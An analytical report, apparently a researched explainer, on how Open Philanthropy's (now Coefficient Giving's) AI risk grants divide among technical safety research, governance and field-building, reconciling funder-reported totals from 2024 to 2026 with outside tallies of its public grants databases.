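# How Open Philanthropy's AI risk grants divide among technical research, governance and field-building

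## The funder, its AI programmes and its public grants data

Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025, is a philanthropic funder and adviser. In 2025 it directed over $1 billion to causes including global health, farm animal welfare, biosecurity and the risks of advanced AI, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation that Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz started in 2011. Moskovitz and Tuna write in *Our Story* that they already knew then that they wanted to give away the vast majority of their wealth. Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell. For most of its history, its people worked mainly as outsourced staff for Good Ventures, according to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025).

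Open Philanthropy funds about a dozen causes, including AI, and is by far the largest donor in AI safety. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 digest for people who seek or give money in the field, puts Open Philanthropy's 2025 AI safety giving at more than six times that of the next largest donor, Longview Philanthropy.

Open Philanthropy began its work on AI risk in 2015, when few other philanthropists took an interest. A year later it estimated a chance of at least 10% that AI would bring changes on the scale of the Industrial Revolution by 2036, but it was much less clear how to respond. Berger and Oehlsen, the chief executive and president, recall in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that as late as 2020 the head of AI governance grantmaking could not say whether tighter regulation would raise or lower the risk of catastrophe. The early money therefore went to academic research,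 new institutions and training. One of these grants, of $250,000 in 2019, went to a student side project that became MATS, a research mentorship programme. Its first cohort had five fellows, and by 2026 it was running several cohorts a year of around 100 scholars each.

### Three categories without a column

Technical AI safety is research on making AI systems safe or measuring their dangers. In June 2025, for example, Open Philanthropy granted $3.39 million to the University of California, Berkeley for a cyberoffense benchmark, which tests what AI models can do in cyberattacks. Such tests are called evaluations.

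AI governance is work on the laws, policies, norms and institutions that shape how people develop and use AI. In the same month the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, received $8.3 million for a programme on AI security and stability.

Field-building, which the funder calls capacity building, enlarges the field through training, fellowships, events, career support and infrastructure. ML4Good received $954,911 that June for its bootcamps, which are short courses for would-be AI safety researchers.

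All three awards appear in Good Ventures' *Grants Database*, which before the rename had five columns: grant, organization, topic, date of award and amount. Open Philanthropy's own database had the same five, with "focus area" in place of "topic". Neither had a column for technical, governance or field-building work, so anyone who wants the split has to read the titles and any summaries and assign each grant by hand.

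In the spring of 2025, Open Philanthropy's AI risk staff were split roughly by type of work, into a technical team, a governance and policy team and a capacity-building team. The programme's page, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, advertised a separate call for proposals for each, with 21 research areas in the technical call and six in the governance call. The organisation presumably has an internal record of which team recommended which grant, but that would not settle how to classify every grant. "Technical AI governance" was one of the six governance areas, and *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* lists more work on methods for gaining high assurance in advanced AI systems among the goals of governance grants. Another reader might well classify that work as technical safety.

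### How the old labels sorted AI grants

Before the rename, Open Philanthropy split the relevant grants between two programmes. One of them, Potential Risks from Advanced AI, listed technical and governance grants together, including $615,000 for a University of Illinois project on cryptographic proofs for AI audits and $5.4 million for the Oxford AI Governance Initiative. By May 2025 the programme had made more than 320 grants, totalling more than $450 million.

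Open Philanthropy funded much of the field-building through a separate programme, Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building. This programme was formerly called "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)", after the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and the view that the far future matters greatly. Open Philanthropy put its total that month at over 1,270 grants and $440 million. The AI programme had given about the same amount of money, but its grants averaged roughly $1.4 million, compared with $350,000 for capacity building. Capacity building therefore makes up a larger share of the two programmes' grants than of their dollars.

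A search on the AI label misses the second programme entirely. Shortly before the rename, the first page of Good Ventures' database listed twenty grants, all from June 2025. Thirteen carried the AI label and came to $29.2 million. Three more, worth $26.8 million, were also for AI work but were listed under the topic "Global Catastrophic Risks", so the search would have missed nearly half the AI money on the page. One page is a small sample, and a single award of $25.6 million to BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses about AI, makes up much of the AI total.

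BlueDot was one of several such cases. Good Ventures' *Showing grants tagged "Global Catastrophic Risks"* lists $6.65 million for field-building by the research group FAR.AI, $1.7 million for a summer fellowship at PIBBSS and $326,630 for an AI safety conference, all from the spring of 2025. On its own site, Open Philanthropy filed $2.3 million for AI fellowships at ERA under capacity building. It gave the same label to its funding for a shared research centre in London and to the grant described in *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0*.

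Adding the whole capacity-building programme to the AI total would overstate AI giving, because the programme also paid for biosecurity work and effective altruism groups, and some of its grants served several causes at once.

Open Philanthropy also filed some field-building grants under its AI label. These included its own AI Fellowship, whose four classes from 2019 to 2022 cost about $7.5 million, and a $2.5 million field-building grant to the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. The June 2025 grant for the ML4Good bootcamp carried the broader label, but Open Philanthropy filed an earlier grant with the same title, for $140,382, under AI. Most likely, the label followed the team that handled the grant. Either way, it is a poor guide to what the money paid for. A tally that treats the AI label as "technical plus governance" will include some field-building grants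 and miss most of the others.

### The funder's own scheme

In 2025 the funder did publish a three-way division of its AI work, but a different one. Berger and Oehlsen sort the grantmaking into visibility (knowing what AI systems can do and where they are heading), safeguards (preventing the worst outcomes) and capacity (the people and organisations needed for both). Their examples spread across the three categories like this:

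| Pillar | Technical AI safety | AI governance | Field-building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Tests for sabotage and dangerous capabilities; research on how performance grows with scale | Strategic analysis and threat modelling; forecasts of when transformative AI may arrive | Journalism and public awareness, at a stretch |
| Safeguards | Methods for overseeing, controlling and interpreting models; information security | Company safety policies, standards, national policy and international coordination | Academic centres and think tanks as homes for researchers |
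| Capacity | | | Fellowships, career advice, events and courses |

Only the capacity pillar matches one of the three categories, field-building, and the match is loose because support for think tanks and academic centres falls under safeguards. The safeguards pillar is the main obstacle because it combines research on the inner workings of models with California's SB 53, a bill to require safety practices of large AI developers. A dollar total for that pillar would not show how much went to technical research and how much to policy, and the essay gives no such totals.

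### What the public record leaves out

Even a perfect sorting of the published grants would be incomplete, because the funder leaves some grants off its site. Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages* gave three kinds of reason for this: some grantees live under governments with a history of targeting people who run charitable projects, some ask for privacy, and some work on contentious political issues, where publicity could help their opponents prepare. Coefficient Giving's current *Our Process for Publishing Grants* gives much the same reasons, describes such cases as rare, and says the "vast majority" of grants are published.

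Other gaps come from timing and bookkeeping. The funder usually publishes entries within a few months of the award, but it sometimes waits for the grantee to announce the grant first, and under the old system a backlog could also delay pages. Some entries combine similar grants, as with the fellowship for university organisers. Since 2023, most pages on grants to individuals have left out the person's name, which makes it harder to tell what the grant was for.

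The effect of these practices is hard to judge from outside, but one comparison suggests that they affect grant counts. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* found 226 grants for 2025 on the public pages of the two funds that now hold most AI work. According to the chief executive's letter, the technical team alone made more than 200 grants that year. That would leave only about two dozen for governance and field-building, which is implausibly few. Ordinary publication delays should have ended for most 2025 awards by the summer of 2026, when the *Bulletin* appeared, so grouped entries or unpublished grants probably explain most of the difference. The *Bulletin* adds that the total of nonpublic AI safety grants is unknown.

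Governance grants may be the most likely to be missing from the public data. This is an inference, because the funder does not break down what it withholds. But the old rules closely match the case of AI regulation, which had become contentious by March 2025. Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, reported a well-organised and vocal lobby against AI safety rules. A project on how language models encode their reasoning has no comparable opponents. However, the funder has published many policy grants, including $240,597 for an initiative on export controls for AI chips and a gift that, according to Open Philanthropy, ended up at the Technology and Security Policy Center of the research organisation RAND. If the inference is right, tallies of public grants understate governance relative to the other two categories, by an amount that nobody outside the funder can calculate.

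The old database generally left out grants that Open Philanthropy's staff advised on but Good Ventures did not pay for. Berger said Open Philanthropy did not want to take undue credit for other donors' work or to confuse their grants with those of Good Ventures. Those other donors supplied about 15% of the funds that Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024, and over $200 million in 2025, up to a fifth of that year's total. Because of these omissions, Berger warned in March 2025 that the database offered an "increasingly inaccurate picture" of the work as a whole. Almost everything in it was also in Good Ventures' own list, and Open Philanthropy was considering retiring it.

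These shares cover every cause, and the gap in the AI data may well be smaller, because the two large multi-donor efforts of the period funded work on lead poisoning and on economic growth and scientific progress, not AI safety. But staff had also recommended that dozens of individual donors make grants totalling tens of millions of dollars across nearly all causes, and some of that money could have gone to AI.

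Outside money also makes the division of grants harder to interpret. Berger cautioned that it was becoming wrong to think of a single funder making decisions from the top, since donors have their own preferences and their dollars are not interchangeable. A growing share for one kind of AI work could reflect a donor's preferences as much as a change in the staff's views.

### The rename and its effect on counting

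Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving mainly because of its work with other donors. Many people treated Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures as the same thing, and the organisation wanted to signal that it was open to others. A smaller reason was confusion with other organisations. Coefficient Giving told readers of the Effective Altruism Forum that journalists had mistaken it for part of OpenAI and that would-be grantees had confused it with the Open Society Foundations. Another smaller reason was that the word "open" no longer fit well. In 2014 it stood partly for unusual transparency, and staff published notes from nearly every conversation with an expert, but the organisation found that this did not scale as it grew.

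On 18 November 2025 the programmes became funds, which outside donors can join. Coefficient Giving (2025) presented this as a way for those donors to support a cause without building everything from scratch. The change also made counting grants less convenient, because a separate list for each fund replaced the single central database. By then the funder had also stopped writing short grant summaries, which it had provided for most grants from 2012 until mid-2025. These often described what a grantee did and sometimes named the team that had recommended the money. Without them, a reader has only the grantee's name to indicate what a later "General Support" grant funded.

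The capacity-building programme's grants are now split between the Navigating Transformative AI Fund and the Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities Fund, which took on the effective altruism community work and work that spans several risks. Although the programme was formally divided, the team kept its members, structure and work. The Opportunities Fund's page lists the team's head, Eli Rose, with the old programme's name still in the job title. Ben Esche, who was on the same team in May 2025, is now one of the AI fund's leads.

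In November 2026 Coefficient Giving's *Navigating Transformative AI* put that fund's total at more than 570 grants and described four kinds of work: technical safety, governance, capacity building, and new projects that would matter most if transformative AI arrives soon. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* explains that a separate team plans for that possibility, alongside teams organised by theme. That team's projects could belong to any of the other three kinds, so the fund's description does not divide the work cleanly into three either.

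The funder's old and new totals are hard to compare. In April 2026, Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* reported a total of more than 250 grants and $400 million. That is too much money for the five months since the rename, so the total must include older grants that the funder has refiled. Yet the old capacity-building programme had reported five times as many grants for about the same sum. The drop in the number of grants might be partly due to grouped entries and partly due to the transfer of AI grants to the other fund.

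A comparison of the old AI label with the new AI fund will therefore show field-building growing within the AI portfolio even if the funder did not change any grants. To track field-building across November 2025, a reader has to look at both programmes before that date and both funds after it, then pick out the AI grants one by one.

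## What the funder reports having committed, 2024 to 2026

Using the funder's own yearly totals avoids that sorting, but the totals go back only to 2024. Most count commitments, meaning money promised in a given year, which the funder may pay out over several years.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety | $46 million (first given as roughly $50 million) | $157 million | – |
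| "Technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding" | $168 million | $351 million | On track for over $1 billion; $352 million in August alone |
| AI governance and policy team | – | Over $140 million | – |

Berger put the 2024 figure at roughly $50 million in March 2025. That November, Coefficient Giving's job advertisement *Senior Program Associate/Associate Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Technical AI Safety* put it at $40 million. In the chief executive's letter the following year, Coefficient Giving restated it as $46 million and reported $157 million for 2025, across more than 200 grants. Rounding might explain the differences, or the funder might have drawn the boundary of technical work slightly differently each time.

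The second row comes from Coefficient Giving's essay on scaling up its AI and biosecurity work. The organization names Emily Oehlsen as the author in its updates on the Effective Altruism Forum. She most likely published the essay in early September 2026, because she gives a total for August and writes that she took over the AI work 18 months earlier, a change Berger announced in March 2025.

### How far the technical share rose

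If the technical money is part of the larger total, its share rose from 27% in 2024 (46 ÷ 168) to 45% in 2025 (157 ÷ 351). The other two figures for 2024 give shares of 24% and 30%, so the choice among them makes little difference. Funding for the rest of the portfolio grew 59%, from $122 million to $194 million, but technical funding more than tripled and accounted for about $111 million of the $183 million increase.

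The larger total is the weak point in this calculation, because Oehlsen describes it as covering "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding work" and doesn't mention governance. She may have meant all the AI grants, since the only other programme she gives totals for is biosecurity. But if she meant the phrase literally, the figure excludes governance grants and the true AI total is higher.

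One published figure for governance helps to show how much this matters. Coefficient Giving's *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, a job advertisement from the spring of 2026, reports that the AI governance and policy team moved over $140 million in 2025. Taking that as $140 million, the two readings divide the year's money as follows:

| 2025 | Governance included in the $351 million | Governance on top of it |
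|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety | $157 million (45%) | $157 million (32%) |
| AI governance | $140 million (40%) | $140 million (29%) |
| Everything else, mostly field-building | $54 million (15%) | $194 million (40%) |
| Total | $351 million | $491 million |

Field-building is either by far the smallest of the three categories or the largest. The share for technical research varies less, from a bit under half in the first case to about a third in the second.

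The technical share rose on both readings. If governance money is additional to the reported total, the 2024 share was below 27%, because adding any governance money would enlarge the total. For the 2025 share to fall to 27%, the governance team would have had to grant about $222 million that year, far more than the figure it advertised.

The evidence is mixed on whether the $491 million or the $351 million reading is right. In November 2025, Coefficient Giving's *Senior Generalist Roles on our Global Catastrophic Risks Team* forecast over $500 million in grants that year across AI, biosecurity, capacity building, forecasting and some special projects. Adding the $65 million that biosecurity received in 2025 to the higher figure gives $556 million, which fits the forecast. The lower figure gives $416 million, so if the forecast was right, at least $84 million would have to come from forecasting,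 special projects and capacity building unrelated to AI.

The literal reading has its own problem in 2024, because it implies that $122 million went to security and field-building that year. Berger wrote in March 2025 that nobody at the organisation had been clearly responsible for AI information security, such as preventing the theft of models, in recent years. Nearly all of the $122 million would then have to be field-building. But the capacity-building programme's total for its entire history up to May 2025 was only about $440 million, and not all of that was for AI. Other teams also funded some field-building, but probably not enough to make up the difference.

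Oehlsen's examples also suggest that the $351 million includes governance grants. She lists the research group Epoch AI among the AI grantees that are scaling up, and Luke Muehlhauser, who heads the governance team, helped recommend renewing its funding. The total probably includes most or all of the governance money. But it could include only the governance team's information security work, since Oehlsen's phrase contains the word "security".

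### What the team figures count

Like the old labels, the $140 million figure groups grants by team rather than by kind of work. Coefficient Giving includes field-building, evaluations and methods for verifying agreements in the governance portfolio. It also cites Cybench, a benchmark of AI models' hacking ability, as an example of the governance team's past security grants. The table therefore counts some technical work and field-building as governance, and the technical team's $157 million leaves out some technical research.

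The word "moved" is also ambiguous, since it might include money from donors other than Good Ventures. The old database mostly omitted those donors' grants. Such donors could matter more for policy than for research. Coefficient Giving argued in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that policy groups benefit from funders who suit their political setting, such as European funders for work on European policy and right-of-centre funders for right-of-centre groups. It was then advising more than 20 individual donors on AI. If the $140 million includes their money and the $351 million does not, the first column of the table overstates governance and understates field-building.

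The letter, the essay and the job advertisements don't give a yearly total for field-building alone. Coefficient Giving reports $400 million for the Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities Fund, but that figure covers many years and includes work beyond AI, so it can't be used instead. The remainder in the table is a rough guide at best. On the first reading, BlueDot's $25.6 million award from June 2025 would alone account for nearly half of the remainder.

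### Why technical spending was low in 2024

One of the two main reasons Berger gave for the small technical total in 2024 was the difficulty of hiring senior people. Ajeya Cotra, who had managed the technical grants, decided that year to focus on tracking AI capabilities and planning for the early arrival of transformative AI. A search for a senior outsider with long experience in technical safety failed, and Peter Favaloro took over the portfolio late in the year.

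The other reason was disappointment with the results of earlier technical grants. Berger said the organisation had been slow to see how progress in AI was changing the potential returns. More capable models let researchers test previously theoretical predictions about dangerous behaviour and try countermeasures. In hindsight, Berger called the rate of spending "too slow" and said the organisation was trying to catch up.

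Research on making models safe received even less. According to Berger, the technical team spent roughly $25 million in 2024 on benchmarks for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. The US and UK governments, OpenAI and Anthropic were already using some of these benchmarks to measure whether AI could help with cyberattacks or the creation of pandemics. If the $25 million is part of the same total, the benchmarks took about half of the year's technical money, leaving between $20 million and $25 million for everything else, including interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings) and alignment (making models pursue the goals people intend).

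Other funders covered some of the shortfall. Coefficient Giving said it was glad that one of them, the independent AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, had been supporting technical work before Coefficient Giving's own expansion.

### How it tripled in 2025

According to Coefficient Giving, shortages of money and talent had replaced a lack of useful research approaches as the main limits on technical safety work by early 2025. The team responded with a detailed request for proposals in listed research areas. Berger wrote in March 2025 that it aimed to allocate at least $40 million over the next few months, and potentially much more. The funder also changed its approval process for these grants to let the team move faster.

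The request clearly contributed to the growth, but the published figures do not show how much. The technical team also gives general support to established organisations. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that one of these, Redwood Research, received $36 million in November 2025. If that award counts towards the technical total, it makes up nearly a quarter of the total.

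A shortage of staff still limited the team's grantmaking. In November 2025 it had three grantmakers and expected to give more than $130 million that year, or over $43 million per grantmaker. Coefficient Giving told applicants that the team had to triage proposals aggressively, and that more staff would let it investigate more of the promising ones and reopen its request for proposals for longer. The 2025 total therefore depended on how much a very small team could process, as well as on how much good research was available.

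Coefficient Giving changed its approval process again in 2026, too late to explain the tripling. By September a typical grant needed active sign-off from only one person besides the lead investigator. The funder approved an initial $10 million for an institute to draw mathematicians into AI safety 12 days after the first conversation.

### Governance turns away from open applications

The governance team launched its first request for proposals in 2024. Applicants began with a short expression of interest, meant to take no more than an hour. Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals* set a usual range for first grants of $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. Both research projects and training programmes could apply, and the examples included fellowships at GovAI and a BlueDot course on AI governance.

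Open Philanthropy had hoped to keep the request for proposals open indefinitely, but closed it on 25 January 2026. According to Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, the funder wanted staff to spend more of their time finding and filling critical gaps themselves. It still expected its total giving to AI governance to grow in 2026.

A staff member described the new approach that May in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The team identifies a missing project, recruits a founder and helps that person start quickly. Missing projects included a credible scorecard for AI companies and technology for verifying agreements. This approach takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications, so the team could not keep the request open as well.

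Governance grants seem to have needed more staff per dollar even before the request closed. In November 2025, Coefficient Giving described its governance group as its largest AI team, with 11 people compared with six on the technical team, but the technical team gave out slightly more that year.

One commenter on the May post disputed that a shortage of grantmakers was holding back the money, and named five organisations, including MATS and the AI evaluator METR, that they thought could put an extra $10 million to good use. According to the reply, good grantees might still have funding gaps because they wanted a wider range of donors, had further plans that fell below the funder's bar, or were waiting for staff to review them. Only the last reason is a staffing problem. To the extent that staff time does limit grants, the division of money among the three kinds of work depends partly on which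 team managed to hire.

Coefficient Giving has since added a second governance team. Its 2026 job advertisement, *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy*, announced a new US AI policy group under Caleb Watney, the managing director of public policy. Coefficient Giving expects each of its grantmakers to allocate tens of millions of dollars a year. A later figure for the original governance team alone might therefore leave out much of the policy money.

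### The jump in 2026

Coefficient Giving's funding expectations for 2026 rose quickly. In March, it warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, because some teams would focus on creating organisations that could absorb more money in 2027 and 2028. In May, it expected to allocate around $1 billion to AI safety and catastrophic biological risk combined. By September, Oehlsen expected over $1 billion for the AI portfolio alone, and biosecurity had already received more than $150 million.

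The $352 million committed in August slightly exceeded the total for all of 2025. These figures partly reflect very large grants, including $160 million for a new alignment research organisation. Some of the new awards cover two or three years, so grantees' spending will grow more slowly than the commitments.

AI also makes up a growing share of the funder's total giving. It was about a quarter of the $650 million the organisation recommended in 2024, and about a third of the total in 2025. Smith reported that Coefficient Giving was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026, which would put AI's share at around half.

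Oehlsen does not divide the 2026 money by type of work, so the technical share for 2026 is unknown and may differ from 2025. With a total this large, a type of work could receive a smaller share but more money. For example, if governance had 40% of $351 million in 2025 and 20% of $1 billion in 2026, its funding would rise by about $60 million.

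## Outside tallies of the grants database

For the years before 2024, the evidence comes from outsiders who added up the grants in Open Philanthropy's public database. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours did this in 2020 to estimate that the effective altruism movement had spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019, but it did not break that total down by kind of work. Later tallies covered more years, and one sorted the grants by category.

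### One figure for all AI safety

The broadest of the older tallies is a guide to AI safety funding published in 2023 and updated in January 2025. It draws on an analysis of the grant databases of Open Philanthropy and several smaller funders. By this count, Open Philanthropy had spent about $336 million on AI safety since 2017, or 12% of its $2.8 billion in total giving.

The guide's figure for 2023 alone was about $46 million, which includes everything its author counted as AI safety. Coefficient Giving's figure for 2024 is also $46 million, but the match is a coincidence because that figure covers technical work. The guide's examples for 2023 include $2.6 million for interpretability research at EleutherAI, $6.9 million for Epoch AI, and $245,000 for MATS training at the company Conjecture.

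The median grant was about $257,000 and the mean was $1.67 million, which implies about 200 grants in the $336 million total. The smaller half of those grants came to at most $26 million, or 8% of the money. Someone could therefore misclassify dozens of small grants with little effect on the dollar shares, but misclassifying one $10 million grant could noticeably change the shares for a whole year.

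Large grants also make the yearly totals fluctuate. In 2021 Open Philanthropy gave $11 million to the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley for five years of work, and the guide's chart counts all of it in 2021. Because the chart covers the whole field, it leaves out Open Philanthropy's grants to the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants of its own, to avoid counting the same money twice. This understates Open Philanthropy's spending on field-building, since the fund often pays for people to retrain or change careers. Open Philanthropy gave the fund $3.1 million in 2023.

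### Barnes's count of technical grants

For *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, published in October 2024, Thomas Barnes downloaded Open Philanthropy's list of grants, kept those with the AI label and split them into "policy" and "non-policy". Barnes then sorted the non-policy grants by research area, such as evaluations, interpretability or field-building. In most cases Barnes had only the grant's title to go on, and warned that there were definitely errors.

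Barnes counted $28 million in grants for technical work in 2024 up to the time of the tally, 68% of it for evaluations and benchmarks. Most of those grants came from a single call for proposals on benchmarks for language models. Excluding evaluations, technical funding peaked at $62.1 million in 2022 and fell to $43.4 million in 2023. Barnes projected $10.8 million for 2024, 83% below the 2022 peak.

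The $43.4 million is hard to reconcile with the guide's figure of $46 million for all of Open Philanthropy's AI safety giving in 2023, which would leave less than $3 million for evaluations and policy together. Both figures were drawn from the same database. The guide's author may have taken the number after the year ended but before Open Philanthropy had published all of its 2023 grants, or may have used a narrower definition of AI safety.

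Barnes also divided the research areas into "direct" work, which aims to make systems safer today, and "investment", which brings benefits later. Barnes counted interpretability, control and robustness as direct work, and field-building and evaluations as investment. Most of the technical money went to investment, but evaluations alone made up 68% of the total, so the investment share doesn't show how much went to field-building.

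### The dispute over evaluations

Barnes worried that the heavy spending on evaluations would help people understand very well when dangerous AI systems emerge but wouldn't stop anyone from building them. Developers might not act even if an evaluation found that a system was dangerous.

Max Nadeau of Open Philanthropy agreed with most of the analysis but rejected the claim that very few of the technical grants were directly aimed at making systems safe. Nadeau conceded that evaluations do not create new technical methods for making AI safe, but argued that they can show what a model is capable of and, when repeated, how fast its abilities are growing. Alarming results may make people more willing to adopt safeguards that require money or effort.

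The disagreement is about whether test results change what developers and governments do. Governments and AI companies have used the benchmarks, which answers the fear that nobody would pay attention. But Barnes doubted that test results would lead anyone to delay a product, and the use of the benchmarks does not settle that.

Open Philanthropy invited further proposals for work on AI evaluations until 1 April 2025, offering grants of $200,000 to $5 million for harder benchmarks, better evaluation methods and more access to models for outside testers.

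The dispute does not affect the three-way division if evaluations count as technical AI safety, but it greatly affects the claim that technical funding collapsed, because Barnes excluded evaluations to reach the 83% figure.

### How far technical funding fell

The projection can be reconstructed from the 32% of $28 million that did not go to evaluations. That is about $9 million, and scaling it from ten months to twelve gives $10.8 million. This accounts for the rest of the calendar year but not for grants that Open Philanthropy had approved but not yet published. Nadeau noted that there were some of these and called the $28 million a modest underestimate.

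Scaled up in the same way, Barnes's $28 million becomes about $34 million for the full year, but the funder later reported $46 million to $50 million. The projection was much closer for evaluations, where the same scaling gives $23 million and Berger reported roughly $25 million for benchmarks. Nearly all of the shortfall was in other technical work, which received $21 million to $25 million, at least twice the projection. That spending was 60% to 66% below Barnes's figure for 2022.

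This correction assumes that the benchmark money is part of the funder's technical total and that "benchmarks" means roughly what Barnes meant by evaluations. Open Philanthropy also ran a 2024 call on the real-world impacts of language models, for example, and Barnes may have counted some of those grants as evaluations. Each $5 million reclassified from other technical work as evaluations adds eight percentage points to the fall. The fall would be 76% if the year's technical total were $40 million, a figure Coefficient Giving once reported.

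A bigger problem is the starting point. Barnes's $62.1 million for 2022 comes from sorting grants into policy and everything else, and "everything else" included a lot of work that few people would call technical safety research. Forty-seven grants that Open Philanthropy made in 2022 under the AI label add up to $72.3 million. Their titles suggest roughly this division:

| Kind of work, judged by title | Amount | Share |
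|---|---|---|
| Technical safety research | $37.7 million | 52% |
| Research on AI trends and forecasting | $15.6 million | 22% |
| Policy and governance | $11.1 million | 15% |
| Training and other field-building | $7.8 million | 11% |

Everything outside the policy row comes to $61.2 million, within $1 million of Barnes's total. The trends row is mostly one $13.3 million grant to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for research on AI trends and impacts. Barnes must have counted that grant as technical, since the 2022 figure could hardly be so high without it. Barnes probably also included several MATS grants and a class of Open Philanthropy's AI Fellowship.

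Berger described the 2024 money as going to "technical AI safety research projects", which sounds closer to the first row alone. The choice of starting point changes the result considerably:

| Technical money in 2024, without evaluations | Fall from Barnes's $62.1 million | Fall from $37.7 million |
|---|---|---|
| $10.8 million (Barnes's projection) | 83% | 71% |
| $21 million (funder's $46 million less benchmarks) | 66% | 44% |
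| $25 million (funder's $50 million less benchmarks) | 60% | 34% |

On any of these figures, funding for technical work other than evaluations shrank between 2022 and 2024. With evaluations included, it is unclear whether funding grew or shrank. The funder's $46 million to $50 million is at least a fifth below Barnes's figure for 2022, but 22% to 33% above the narrower one. The narrower figure is only as reliable as the reading of titles it is based on, and it includes general support for organisations that did more than research, such as $5.2 million for the Center for AI Safety.

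The year 2022 was also an unusual baseline. More than half of the $72.3 million came from three entries: the MIT grant, $10.7 million for Redwood Research and $14.5 million for a group of alignment projects on deep learning. The trend would have been different if one or two awards of that size had fallen in another year.

Hiring problems explain part of the decline, but Favaloro gave another reason on the Effective Altruism Forum. When staff looked for opportunities they were missing, they were somewhat surprised by how few excellent projects were ready for funding. Faster hiring alone may therefore not have been enough to increase Open Philanthropy's grantmaking.

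### Field-building outside the AI label

Brian Tan raised a different objection, that Barnes's search on the AI label had missed the field-building in the capacity-building programme. For 2022, the database lists 44 grants under that programme's old name, totalling $72.5 million, almost exactly as much as the 47 under the AI label. None of their titles mentions AI. They include $2 million in general support for BlueDot Impact and $4.5 million for Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, a forum with a lot of AI safety discussion. Others are much further from AI safety, such as $8.9 million for a coworking space in Harvard Square.

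Nobody can tell from these titles how much of the money brought people into AI safety. If a quarter of it did, field-building would have been about 29% of the combined AI money in 2022 rather than 11%, and if half did, it would have been 41%. Field-building's share depends mostly on how to count general support for the effective altruism movement, some of whose members went on to work on AI.

Policy training grants are also hard to classify, though less money is involved. The governance row for 2022 includes $2 million for an AI policy training programme at the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, and $239,061 for a policy fellowship at Georgetown University. Counting both as field-building would lower the governance total from $11.1 million to $8.9 million. Adding trends and forecasting to governance, as some of the funder's programme descriptions would suggest, would instead raise it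 to $26.8 million, or 37% of the money under the AI label.

### The public lists for 2025

The newest tally does not sort the grants by kind of work at all. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* simply adds up the 2025 entries on the pages of the two funds that took over the AI and capacity-building programmes. In the summer of 2026 this gave about $400 million and 226 grants. By November the figures had grown slightly:

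| Fund | Grants in 2025 | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Navigating Transformative AI | 189 | $324.3 million |
| Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities | 43 | $85.0 million |
| Both | 232 | $409.3 million |

This total is $58 million more than the $351 million that Coefficient Giving reported for its AI work in 2025, probably mainly because the *Bulletin* counts the whole Opportunities Fund as AI safety. The AI fund's list adds up to $27 million less than the reported figure, so some of the Opportunities money must also belong to AI, unless that list is incomplete. If the list is complete and contains only AI work, AI's share of the Opportunities Fund would be a little under a third.

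It seems more likely, judging by the same lists, that the $351 million includes governance. If it does not, the AI total for 2025 was about $491 million, which is $82 million more than the two funds' lists combined, even with every Opportunities grant counted as AI. A few large unpublished grants could explain the difference, but leaving out a sixth of the money fits poorly with the funder's statement that it publishes the vast majority of its grants.

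In the two weeks to 1 October 2026, the Opportunities Fund's listed total for 2025 fell from $97 million to about $85 million, which suggests that the funder moves grants to other years or categories as well as adding new ones. The number of 2025 grants listed in the two funds rose by only six between the summer and November, so slow publication explains little of the difference between the lists and the technical team's own count of more than 200 grants that year.

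Figures for the current year are much less reliable, as Barnes's projection showed for 2024. By the autumn of 2026, the two funds had listed $287 million in grants for the year, less than Coefficient Giving had committed to its AI work in August alone. The missing awards include $160 million for Resolution, the new alignment research organisation, and more than $70 million for Redwood Research. Both are for technical work, so sorting the 2026 lists now would greatly understate the technical share. Governance grants may be the most likely to stay unpublished permanently, which would understate the governance share, but delays in publishing very large research grants can have the opposite effect.

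No published tally appears to give dollar totals for all three categories. Barnes's post comes closest, but it has no total for policy grants and leaves out the capacity-building programme. A new tally would be easier to start with the free database that *Announcing Trace* introduced in August 2026. The database covers more than 4,500 grants from over 700 funders, worth $2.8 billion, and anyone can download it or break it down by cause area. It includes Coefficient Giving's public grants, along with marked estimates where funders publish no figures. The announcement does not divide Coefficient Giving's AI grants into technical, governance and field-building work.

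## Large grants and grants that fit more than one category

A few very large grants can determine how the money divides. Four of them, one to OpenAI and three to a think tank at Georgetown University, total $132 million, or as much as 29% of everything Open Philanthropy had given under its AI label by May 2025.

### OpenAI and Georgetown

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $30 million in general support to OpenAI, then a non-profit. Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, reported in *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018* that its AI grants that year totaled about $40 million, so OpenAI received about three quarters. Three technical grants, to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Berkeley AI Research and Percy Liang's lab at Stanford, totaled another $6.5 million, which left about $3.5 million for everything else. Technical research received about 91% of the year's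 AI money if the OpenAI grant counts as technical, and about 16% if it doesn't.

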